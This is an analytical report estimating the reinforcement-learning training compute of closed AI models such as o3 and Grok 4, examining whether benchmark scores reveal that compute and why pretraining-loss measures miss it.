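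Timing, however, could make this upper bound too low. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 may also have had months of further training on the next year's budget, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's research compute spending was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025. This method adds nothing yet for Grok 4, because the $490 million is an estimate of chip-hours expressed in dollars, not a reported budget.

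### How many steps fit in the time available

RL steps have to happen in order, because the model that writes the attempts for one step is the product of the step before. That limits how many steps a developer can run between finishing a base model and releasing the result:

maximum steps ≈ time available ÷ duration of one step

Machine Learning at Scale's *Your RL Training Loop Is a Distributed Systems Problem* relays a worked example from the AI company Hugging Face. A 32-billion-parameter model on one H100 generates about 1,200 tokens per second across all concurrent attempts. A training step with 64 problems and eight attempts at each requires about 16 million tokens if attempts average 32,000 tokens. Generating them takes nearly four hours on one H100 and about 28 minutes on eight.

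More chips shorten the step only until each attempt runs as fast as it can. At 50 tokens per second, the speed R1 achieved for customers, an attempt of 32,000 tokens takes almost 11 minutes however many chips the developer owns. In practice, the step lasts as long as its longest attempt, which can be several times the average. If the longest is 100,000 tokens, generation takes 33 minutes. *APRIL* (2025), a paper on speeding up generation, reports that it takes more than 90% of RL running time, so learning and everything else would add about four minutes. At 37 minutes per step, about 4,700 steps fit in the four months between o1 and o3, and about 5,800 fit in Grok 4's 150 days.

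Converting a limit on steps into a limit on compute requires an assumption about the size of each step. Xiaomi's batches of 25,000 attempts are the largest among the open recipes described earlier. Suppose o3 and Grok 4 each had 100 billion active parameters and used batches of that size, with attempts averaging 30,000 tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, each step would take 6e20 FLOP. o3 could then have used up to 2.8e24 FLOP in the four months, and Grok 4 up to 3.5e24 FLOP in the 150 days.

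The result for o3 is close to the guess from R1, but partly by luck, since the assumed model size is invented. The calculation is more informative for Grok 4. xAI would have needed about 310,000 attempts per step to use 123 million chip-hours at 10% utilization, and more than 3 million per step to match Grok 3's 4.6e26 FLOP. A larger model or longer attempts with tools would reduce these numbers, but RL would need a lot of both to equal pretraining in FLOP. This is another reason to think xAI was comparing chip-hours.

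Batch size is the weak point in these bounds, because a developer can keep enlarging its batches to occupy its chips. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* points out that slow generation on older hardware leads to larger batches and fewer steps in a few months. A batch ten times as large uses ten times the compute, even though the model may not learn ten times as much from it.

Asynchronous training also raises the limit on the number of steps, because the trainer can use attempts that began several steps earlier. Khatri and colleagues found that delays of up to eight steps worked well. With an eight-step delay, a step can take as little as an eighth of the time of the longest attempt. This raises the figure for o3 from 2.8e24 to about 2.2e25 FLOP, if there are enough chips to run steps at that rate.

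Developers can't extend the lag forever. In a study of queues of finished attempts waiting for the trainer, Applied Compute, a company that researches RL training, found that discarding attempts above a maximum age skews training towards short ones, because long attempts are more likely to be too old by the time they finish. *APRIL* instead starts more attempts than it needs, stops generating once enough have finished, and continues the incomplete ones in later steps, so the longest attempt doesn't hold up the batch. This sped up generation by at most 44%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

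It is also unclear when o3's reinforcement learning began. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and o3 may have continued from o1's parameters instead of starting again from the base model. In that case, the training steps could have been spread over eleven months, nearly three times the gap between the o1 and o3 releases.

### When tenfold steps run out

The last method uses the growth trend in RL compute. In May 2025, Epoch AI argued that RL compute couldn't keep growing tenfold every few months. While RL is a small part of a model's total training compute, multiplying it by ten adds little to the total. Once RL makes up most of the total, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run nearly ten times as large. The largest runs were growing only about fourfold a year, because developers were adding chips and money at about that rate. Epoch AI forecast that RL would reach the scale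 of the largest runs by 2026 and then slow to their growth rate.

The forecast can be reproduced by starting RL compute at R1's level in January 2025 and growing it tenfold every four months, while the largest training runs start at 1e26 FLOP and grow fourfold a year. RL compute then grows about 6.3 times every four months relative to those runs.

| Starting value for R1 | Gap to 1e26 FLOP | Time to close it | Convergence |
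|---|---|---|---|
| 6e23 FLOP (early estimate) | 170 times | 11 months | End of 2025 |
| 1.9e22 FLOP (from disclosed figures) | 5,300 times | 19 months | August 2026 |

A thirtyfold error in the starting value moves the date by only eight months, and using Grok 3's 4.6e26 FLOP as the size of the largest runs adds about three more. The growth argument is therefore unusually robust to errors in either figure, but it depends on the tenfold steps continuing until RL catches up. Epoch AI based the pace largely on the single step from o1 to o3. It also warned that developers might run out of suitable problems first, or that experiments might use up the compute they had hoped to put into final runs.

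Epoch AI revisited the question in September 2025 and reached a similar conclusion, arguing that the growth couldn't last much more than another year because tripling post-training compute would soon mean nearly tripling the whole training budget. It added that people and time also limit growth, arguing that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 partly because OpenAI couldn't collect the data and run the experiments for a larger RL run quickly enough.

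Evidence from late 2026 suggests that growth in RL compute did slow. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 1e26 FLOP, including RL. If RL compute had grown tenfold every four months from even the lowest R1-based estimate for o3, 1.9e23 FLOP in April 2025, it would have passed 1e26 FLOP by March 2026. Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions, and its RL may have started from a lower level than OpenAI's, but the tenfold trend did not carry most of its 2026 models past 1e26 FLOP.

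The growth argument sets only a loose limit on o3, since it implies only that o3's RL compute was below the largest total of the time, which was Grok 3's. Another Epoch AI remark, from September 2025, gives a tighter limit. It named o3 among the models that used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1e25 FLOP, so o3's total was below 6.3e25 FLOP. Subtracting 3.8e25 FLOP for GPT-4o leaves at most 2.5e25 FLOP for everything after pretraining.

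This cap is an expert judgment rather than a measurement. Epoch AI lists o3 among models above 1e25 FLOP but gives no figure and marks the entry as speculative. The figure for GPT-4o is also rough, because Epoch AI inferred it from benchmark scores. If GPT-4o used half as much compute, the compute left for o3's RL under the cap would rise to 4.4e25 FLOP.

### One interval for each model

| Method | o3's RL compute | Grok 4's RL compute | Weak point |
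|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 2e23 to 6e24 FLOP, from R1 | 5e25 to 5e26 FLOP, from Grok 3's compute | How the closed model compares with the anchor |
| Hardware | Below 8e26 | Below 4e26 to 8e26 | Utilization; other uses of the chips |
| Budget | Below 3e25 | – | Share for final runs is itself an estimate |
| Time | 3e24 to 2e25 with Xiaomi's batch size | 4e24 to 3e25 with Xiaomi's batch size | Developers can enlarge batches |
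| Growth | Below 2.5e25 | Below 5e26 | Relies on estimates of other models' totals |

A reasonable interval for o3's RL compute is 1e23 to 3e25 FLOP, with a best guess of about 2e24. The lower end, which isn't a hard floor, is half the smallest figure in the first row, in case OpenAI was twice as efficient as DeepSeek. The upper end comes from the budget and growth methods, which agree closely but both rely on Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's other models. The best guess assumes that o1 needed about ten times as much RL compute as R1 because its model was larger and it used more tokens. It would make o3's RL compute about 5% of GPT-4o's compute, with a range of 0.3% to 79% across the interval.

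Nearly all of this width comes from one missing number, o1's RL compute. If the tenfold step is right, o1 could have used between half and about 160 times as much as R1. If OpenAI published o1's GPU-hours, the remaining uncertainty would be mostly about utilization, and the interval would shrink from a factor of 300 to a factor of four or five.

For Grok 4, the interval is 2e25 to 4e26 FLOP, with a best guess of about 6e25. The lower end uses half of Epoch AI's chip-hour estimate and R1-Zero's utilization. The upper end assumes that xAI's whole cluster ran only RL from February to July at 20% utilization. That is very unlikely, but the resulting figure is close to what xAI's slide would imply if the slide compared FLOP. The best guess uses half of Epoch AI's chip-hour estimate and 13% utilization, near the middle of the range Denain and Wu assumed.

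Utilization accounts for a factor of 5.4 between the lower and upper bounds, more than the factor of 4.1 from the number of chip-hours. Better information about xAI's cluster would therefore help less than it would for a pretraining run, where utilization rarely varies by more than a factor of two.

By the best guesses, Grok 4's RL used about 30 times as much compute as o3's, which would fit Jimmy Ba's claim that it used ten times as much as any other model's. But the intervals for the two estimates overlap slightly, so the two runs could have been about the same size.

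## Whether performance reveals how much compute was used

The bounds in the previous section relied on chips, budgets and batch sizes, which OpenAI and xAI mostly keep private. But both companies publish benchmark scores. If more RL compute reliably produces higher scores, an outsider could estimate the compute from the scores.

Researchers can now forecast how a model's score will rise over a single RL run. Estimating compute from a score is much less reliable, because near the top of the curve a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute. The score also depends on the base model, the training problems and how long the model reasons before it answers.

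### Forecasting a score from compute

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how scores grow with RL compute. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and kept 1,000 problems out of the training set. After every 100 steps, the model attempted each of those problems 16 times. The share of correct attempts, R, followed an S-shaped curve as the compute used so far, C, increased:

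R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the ceiling that the score would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the score climbs around that point. For example, a model that starts at 0.2 and has a ceiling of 0.6 reaches 0.4 at C_mid. If B is 1, it reaches 0.5 at three times C_mid.

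The team combined the best training choices from its experiments into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested it on the 100,000 GPU-hour run described earlier. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the scores in the second half closely followed the forecast. The method also worked on Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, where a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours predicted the scores up to 45,000. These forecasts extend to two to three times the compute used to fit the curves, whereas compute increased tenfold from o1 to o3.

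Each curve applies to one model, one set of training problems and one recipe. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one experiment. Using larger batches and raising the limit on answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens each slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling. A recipe that looks worse with little compute can therefore perform better with more. Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's score using a sixth of the RL compute that model used.

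### Running the curve backwards

Rearranging the formula gives the compute behind a known score:

C = C_mid × ((R − R₀) ÷ (A − R))^(1/B)

The next table applies it to an invented model that starts at 0.2. Each entry is a multiple of C_mid.

| Score | A = 0.60, B = 1 | A = 0.58, B = 1 | A = 0.62, B = 1 | A = 0.60, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.55 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 2.6 |
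| 0.58 | 19 | No finite answer | 9.5 | 4.4 |

In the first column of results, raising the score from 0.55 to 0.58 nearly triples the estimated compute. The formula divides by the gap between the score and the ceiling, so the estimate grows without limit as that gap approaches zero.

The ceilings of 0.58 and 0.62 reflect the ±0.02 margin of error on A that Khatri and colleagues estimated by training the same model three times with the same recipe. They had every data point from their own runs, yet that margin is enough to change an estimate of 19 times C_mid to 9.5 times, or to make an estimate impossible.

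Published benchmark scores are also noisy. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points, more than the difference between 0.55 and 0.58. Developers often average over many attempts, which reduces the effect of luck on individual problems, but the result still depends on the same 30 problems.

For a closed model, an outsider usually knows R and may know R₀ if the developer has published a score for the base model. Borrowing the other three values (the ceiling, B and C_mid) from an open recipe is risky even when the recipes look alike. For a score of 0.50, a starting score of 0.2 and B at 1, the compute estimate is 15 times C_mid if the ceiling is 0.52, but 2.7 times C_mid if the ceiling is 0.61. In Khatri and colleagues' experiment, changing the precision of one layer produced the difference between those two ceilings.

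OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 contain several points each, which could help determine the shape of the curve. But their compute axes are relative, so even a perfect fit would give o3's compute only as a multiple of C_mid, which is unknown.

Khatri and colleagues measured C in GPU-hours, and some of their improvements, such as PipelineRL, worked by reducing the time chips sat idle. A C_mid from their work therefore depends on their chips and software, and converting it to FLOP raises the problem of utilization again.

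The estimate also depends on which score is used. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to scores on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, which outsiders can't do for a closed model. On public benchmarks, their small-batch runs stopped improving early, while scores on the held-out problems kept rising. An outsider looking only at the benchmarks would have missed all the compute used after that point.

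Some measures of performance may be easier to work with than others. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) describes agents trained with RL in two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Their Elo rating, a relative measure of skill like the one used in chess, was much more predictable than their average score, and the fitted laws held for runs with up to 100 times more compute than those used for fitting. An Elo rating also has no fixed maximum, so results don't bunch up near the top as they do on a percentage scale. But these agents were not language models, and the researchers still had to fit the laws to their own smaller runs.

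### What Ord read from OpenAI's charts

The best-known attempt to link OpenAI's scores to its RL compute is Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). Ord compared raising a score by using more RL compute in training with raising it by using more inference compute, which mostly means letting the model reason for longer before it answers.

OpenAI's launch charts for o1 plot accuracy on AIME against inference compute and RL compute, each over a hundredfold range. Accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute, compared with 100 times more inference compute. The later chart for o3 shows a similar slope, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold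 increase in RL compute.

The figure of 10,000 is rounded. A rise of 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute implies that a 60-point rise would take about 4,300 times more compute, while the o3 chart implies about 7,400 times. The two slopes differ by 6%, but the resulting multiples differ by 70%. This difference hardly affects a rough comparison between training and inference, but it matters a lot when using the slope to estimate compute.

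Even a correct slope of performance against compute can't be used to determine the absolute amount of compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME 2024 over 10,400 steps, so its cumulative compute grew more than 10,000-fold between the first step and the last. OpenAI's o3 chart shows almost the same gain and the same growth in compute. Yet R1-Zero's whole run took about 1.3e22 FLOP, while the previous section's best guess for o3 is 2e24, about 150 times as much.

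Ord inferred from the two slopes that a tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute. OpenAI indicated that o3 used ten times the RL compute of o1, and on OpenAI's chart of performance against tokens, o3 reaches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. This supports Ord's estimate for these two models, although the improvement could also have come from better training methods.

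Ord then applied the same relationship to GPT-5, for which OpenAI gave no RL compute multiple. o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to get the same score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Ord wrote that this would fit a further tenfold increase in RL compute from o3 to GPT-5.

That figure is possible. The previous section's middle estimates imply that GPT-4.5 used about 2e26 FLOP, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less. If GPT-5 has GPT-4o's base model, which took 3.8e25 FLOP to train, its RL used less than 1.6e26 FLOP. If that was ten times what o3's RL used, o3's RL used less than 1.6e25 FLOP, about half the upper end of o3's estimated interval.

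But the evidence for the tenfold increase is too weak to justify narrowing the interval. A developer can train a model to reason more concisely, and that alone would reduce the tokens it needs. OpenAI also had four months between o3 and GPT-5 to improve its training problems and algorithms. Each of these changes would look like extra RL compute on Ord's charts.

Ord also argued that other leading companies' RL probably doesn't scale notably better than OpenAI's, because their base models and reasoning models perform about as well as OpenAI's. He is assuming that similar scores mean similar compute, but a company with a more efficient method could have reached the same scores with less RL compute.

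### The objections to Ord's figures

Ord's essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), was partly a reply to earlier critics. In the LessWrong discussion of it, Ord recalls that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had said RL makes models much better at the same number of tokens. Josh You of Epoch AI had argued that the growth in tokens was a one-off and that further gains would come from RL. Ord considered the charts clear evidence against both claims. They are only partial evidence, since o3 matching o1 with a third of the tokens is itself a gain from training. Ord's point is that this gain took about ten times as much RL compute.

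One commenter objected that Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference can't hold everywhere. Grok 4 probably had at least 10,000 times more RL than its purely pretrained version, so by Ord's rate the pretrained version should match it if given 100 times more inference, which seems very unlikely. On this view, RL raises the level at which extra reasoning stops helping. Ord replied that RL does make longer reasoning useful, and that most of its benefit comes from this. In a comparison of two Claude models, the one with RL could make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long.

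The two largely agreed about what RL does. This makes scores harder to interpret, because when a model reasons at length, its score reflects both its training and the number of tokens it used.

Ord had linked the shallow slope to how little RL learns from each attempt, which gives it less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. A commenter whom Ord calls Jacob pointed out that a constant disadvantage would move the whole curve to the right without making it less steep. The slope would be lower only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

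Longer answers could have that effect, because a longer attempt still gives the model only one right-or-wrong result. Ord noted that R1-Zero's answers grew fairly steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over some 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times as many steps. This alone would halve the slope on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis. Two developers could also get different slopes simply because one kept its answers short.

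Jacob expected the penalty to be smaller than Ord's estimate. Ord had combined the exchange rate with outside estimates that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference, which implies that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take a million times more RL compute. Jacob guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, which implies 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute for the same match. Neither figure is based on much data, and multiplying exponents magnifies any error in them.

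Ord softened his conclusion slightly over the following weeks. The first version, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published on 20 October 2025, allowed for one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase in RL. The November version allows for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) raises a more serious objection to inferring compute from performance. It accepts that RL gains come largely with longer reasoning but considers the data on RL scaling thin, because Ord read slopes from a few points on charts whose compute figures OpenAI had removed. This criticism is a little too harsh, since OpenAI released one version of the o1 charts with relative compute marked on the axes, and that version confirms the hundredfold range.

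Epoch AI's stronger point is that better algorithms can change the slope. It notes that ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, though at much lower compute than OpenAI's runs. If OpenAI doubled its slope in the same way, a gain of 60 points would take 100 times more compute instead of 10,000, and the score alone wouldn't show which amount was used. Epoch AI expects considerable progress since o3, because OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the training budget.

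One of Epoch AI's own examples shows that the exchange rate can be badly misleading. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. Ord's rate would convert this 8.6-fold reduction into about 74 times more RL compute in eight months. But GPT-5.2's tokens cost about three times as much, which suggests a larger model, and developers had by then learned to train models to reason more concisely.

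Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that newer models may use more tokens because they take on larger tasks. If a new model does better while its cost stays the same fraction of a human's cost for the task, inference scaling didn't cause the improvement. Ord's method works best where models attempt the same problems, as on AIME, and is harder to apply to long software projects, which much of the recent RL has targeted.

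### A joint law for pretraining and RL

Khatri and colleagues compared recipes on a few base models and left the effect of pretraining for later work. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied pretraining and post-training together. They used chess because ordinary language models would have required far too much compute.

The researchers trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human chess games, using a vocabulary of 81 tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on reasoning examples made up of possible continuations written out as moves. In the RL stage, the models attempted chess puzzles and got a reward of 1 only if every move was correct. The researchers ran RL on 36 combinations of pretraining and RL budgets.

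Most runs were too short to reach a ceiling. An S-curve's ceiling is impossible to determine from its early part, and only the 20-million-parameter model had enough data for a full fit. Shen and colleagues therefore used a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount to the score:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(RL compute ÷ reference compute)

Here, f is the expected score at a reference amount of RL compute, and g is the gain from each further tenfold increase. Models with lower pretraining loss, meaning they predicted unseen games better, tended to score higher after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.99 at the highest reference level. The gain g was larger for models that had trained on more tokens, and slightly larger for bigger models.

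With f and g known, the law can be inverted just like the S-curve:

RL compute = reference compute × 10^((score − f) ÷ g)

Estimated RL compute grows exponentially with the score gain attributed to RL, so the estimate is very sensitive to assumptions about the base model. If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds ten points to the score, underestimating the base model's contribution by five points makes the estimate about 3.2 times too high. Developers rarely publish the pretraining loss of closed models, and models with equal loss can still differ in ability.

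The type of score also matters a great deal. RL steadily improved the models' chance of solving a puzzle on one attempt. For all but the smallest model, RL barely changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed, and sometimes reduced it slightly. More pretraining often helped more than RL did. A benchmark result that counts the best of many attempts may therefore contain very little information about RL.

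Shen and colleagues also looked for the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. At small budgets, nearly everything should go to pretraining, because RL achieves little on a weak base model. As the budget grows, further pretraining brings smaller gains, so the best share for RL rises. For the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32% of total compute across the range of best results. The fitted law gives a best share of about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million.

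If developers divide their compute well, an outsider could estimate a model's pretraining compute and use these percentages to calculate its RL compute. Extrapolating the trend seen between 50 million and 680 million parameters would give a best RL share of about 43% at 100 billion parameters. If o3 had that many active parameters and GPT-4o's 3.8e25 FLOP of pretraining, its RL compute would be 2.9e25 FLOP, at the top of the previous section's interval.

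The open recipes show why this doesn't work. For a model with 42 billion active parameters, such as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the same line gives an RL share of about 41%. But that model's RL used at most about 2% as much compute as its pretraining. Either Xiaomi was very far from the best split, or the best split for language models is very different from the one for chess, and both could easily be true.

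Shen and colleagues warn against using their numbers as predictions for language models. Chess has exact answers and needs almost no knowledge of the world. Their simulated budgets stop at 1e21 FLOP, and GPT-4o's pretraining took about 38,000 times that. They also measure compute budgets in FLOP, while developers pay for chip time. RL gets fewer FLOP out of each chip-hour, so a developer with a fixed budget would choose less RL than the law suggests.

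The team did find the same general pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters. They stopped its pretraining at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then ran RL from each. Later checkpoints scored higher after RL and improved faster. This makes it more likely that the base model matters in the same way elsewhere, but because the team tested only one model size, it is weak evidence about how the best RL share changes with scale.

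### A test on R1-Zero and o3

Comparing R1-Zero with o3 is a simple test of whether performance reveals RL compute. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME, and o3 scored about 88% on OpenAI's chart. The slope of that chart is 15.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, so a gap of ten points corresponds to 4.5 times more compute. Multiplying R1-Zero's 1.3e22 FLOP by 4.5 gives 5.8e22 for o3, which is below the entire interval from the previous section and about a thirty-fifth of that section's best guess.

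The two scores may come from different versions of AIME, and 88% is close enough to the maximum that the line has probably begun to flatten. Better data could correct both problems, but differences in how the two companies trained their models would remain.

Distillation is the most damaging of these differences, because it can raise a model's score before RL begins. In the invented example above, a score of 0.50 implied three times C_mid when the model started at 0.2. If training on a teacher's examples had already brought the model to 0.4, it would need only C_mid, and if that training had brought it to 0.50, it would need no RL compute. Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Llama-Nemotron Ultra both went through this kind of fine-tuning before RL. It is also hard to decide how much compute to attribute to a distilled model, since, as Epoch AI notes, one could argue for counting the compute used to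 train the larger teacher model.

Longer answers can have an even larger effect. By Ord's exchange rate, letting a model use twice as many tokens improves its score about as much as using four times as much RL compute, and ten times as many tokens has the effect of a hundred times as much. If o3's tenfold increase over o1 in training compute is separate from its tenfold increase in tokens used to answer, comparing each model's best score would suggest that o3 had 1,000 times as much RL compute as o1, when it really had ten times as much. Scores are comparable only when the models use the same number of tokens, and many announcements leave out token counts.

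Better training problems raise scores without adding compute. Khatri and colleagues reached a higher performance ceiling just by dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. Scores also depend on how closely the training problems match the benchmark. A developer that trains mostly on competition mathematics will score well on AIME for the amount of RL compute it uses, while one that uses ten times as much on software tasks may see little change in its AIME score. Much of the RL since o3 has gone into new areas such as software, so estimating compute from AIME scores could lead to a large underestimate for recent models.

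The base model can bias the estimate in either direction. An outsider who applied the 8-billion-parameter model's curve to Scout's score would have overestimated Scout's RL compute at least sixfold. They would underestimate the compute if a weak base model had needed a lot of RL to catch up.

Scores are also a poor guide to total training compute once a model has had RL. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, reasoning models did as well on three benchmarks as ordinary models of similar scale would with ten times the training compute. Yet R1's RL added less than 1% to the compute used to train its base model. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's training compute from benchmark scores, which is reasonable for a model without this kind of training. The same method could overestimate R1's total compute by a factor of about ten.

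## Why estimates built on pretraining miss the difference

Most outside estimates of training compute start from pretraining. When a model has had a lot of RL, such an estimate can omit part of the compute. It can also give the same value to models that share a base, however much their later training differs. The omitted compute is still modest for most models discussed so far. The second problem is more serious, and loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show how large it can be.

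### The share left out

If RL uses r times as much compute as pretraining, a pretraining-only estimate omits r ÷ (1 + r) of the total.

| RL relative to pretraining | Share of the total omitted | True total ÷ estimate | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1.05 | o3, best guess |
| 20% | 17% | 1.2 | Between the best guess for Grok 4 (13%) and the estimate for Beam (28%) |
| 100% | 50% | 2 | Grok 4, if xAI's slide compared FLOP |
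| 300% | 75% | 4 | None known for RL alone; Composer 2.5 may exceed it if all later training counts |

Leaving out reinforcement-learning compute equal to 5% or 17% of pretraining compute hardly matters for a closed model, because a guess about its parameters and tokens can easily be off by a factor of two. When reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, leaving it out causes an error just as large. The omission always lowers the estimate, so averaging over many models doesn't remove the error.

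Leaving out RL compute distorts comparisons between models more than it distorts the total for a single model. Suppose one developer pretrains a base model with 2e25 FLOP and uses 6e25 on RL, while another pretrains with 5e25 and uses an additional 5% of that on RL. A pretraining-only estimate puts the second model's compute at 2.5 times the first's, although the first used about 1.5 times as much in total.

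Beam's RL makes up about 22% of its training FLOP but probably more than 70% of its chip-hours, judging by the hours DeepSeek needed for the same amount of pretraining. An estimate of Beam's training cost based on pretraining alone would be less than a third of the true figure.

### Models with the same loss and different scores

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.92 and 0.5 gives 0.69. The average over every token in a test text is the model's loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity.

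Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 and, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed loss as a common measure on which developers could base shared safety standards. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also published the losses of Anthropic's models, but objected that loss doesn't depend on RL.

To show what loss misses, Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines many benchmarks into one scale by estimating both how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is, so a model gets more credit for succeeding at hard tests than at easy ones. The scale has no natural unit, and ten points near the bottom needn't be the same improvement as ten near the top. As a rough guide, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models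 improve 52%* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the best models gain 16.6 points a year.

The fullest set of figures from the two companies appears in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss (own company's test) | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
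| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The score rises by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, equal to about 16 months of progress at Epoch AI's pace, while the loss barely changes. A pretraining-only estimate would put all three models at GPT-4o's 3.8e25 FLOP.

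GPT-4.5 scores 12 points below o3 and only 10 above GPT-4o. Yet its loss is clearly lower than o3's, and the middle estimates used earlier put its compute at about 2e26 FLOP, five times GPT-4o's. An outsider who ranked the models by pretraining would therefore put GPT-4.5 well ahead of o3.

RL compute doesn't explain the whole gap, because o3 also reasons at length before it answers. Ord argues that RL helps largely by making longer reasoning useful. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki also wrote that writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't lower a model's loss. Loss therefore doesn't reflect either the RL or the longer reasoning that RL makes useful.

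The three Claude Sonnet models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their losses are equal to three decimal places, but the last scores 10.5 points higher than the first. Most of the gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model with an extended reasoning mode. Anthropic's newer models include a reversal like the one between GPT-4.5 and o3. An unreleased model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while Opus 5.5 had a higher loss but scored 1.6 points more.

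In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. Pretraining compute likewise sets a lower bound on total compute but no upper bound.

Kaplan was arguing against a limit based mainly on loss, so he had reason to pick examples where loss does badly. But the losses for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 are OpenAI's own measurements, and OpenAI doesn't dispute the general point. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki himself named, including that loss doesn't account for advances outside pretraining.

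The index scores come from Anthropic, which tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. This difference in testing could easily explain the three-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but it is much less likely to explain the 22-point gap between two OpenAI models.

### Why the two companies' losses can't be compared

Losses reported by different companies can't be compared directly, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. OpenAI uses held-out code from its own codebase, and some text is easier to predict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss of 0.279 is far below GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, but that doesn't mean the 2024 model is better at predicting text than Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026.

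Average loss also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000 across all its tokens. If one model splits the document into 1,000 tokens and the other uses longer tokens and needs only 800, their average losses are 1.0 and 1.25. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes, but both companies would also have to use the same test text.

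This may be a problem even within OpenAI's series. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that the chart might not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If it doesn't, the small fall in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-4o (from about 0.91 to 0.904) could understate how much better GPT-4o is at prediction. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all came after the change, so it shouldn't affect comparisons between them.

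### What equal loss leaves open

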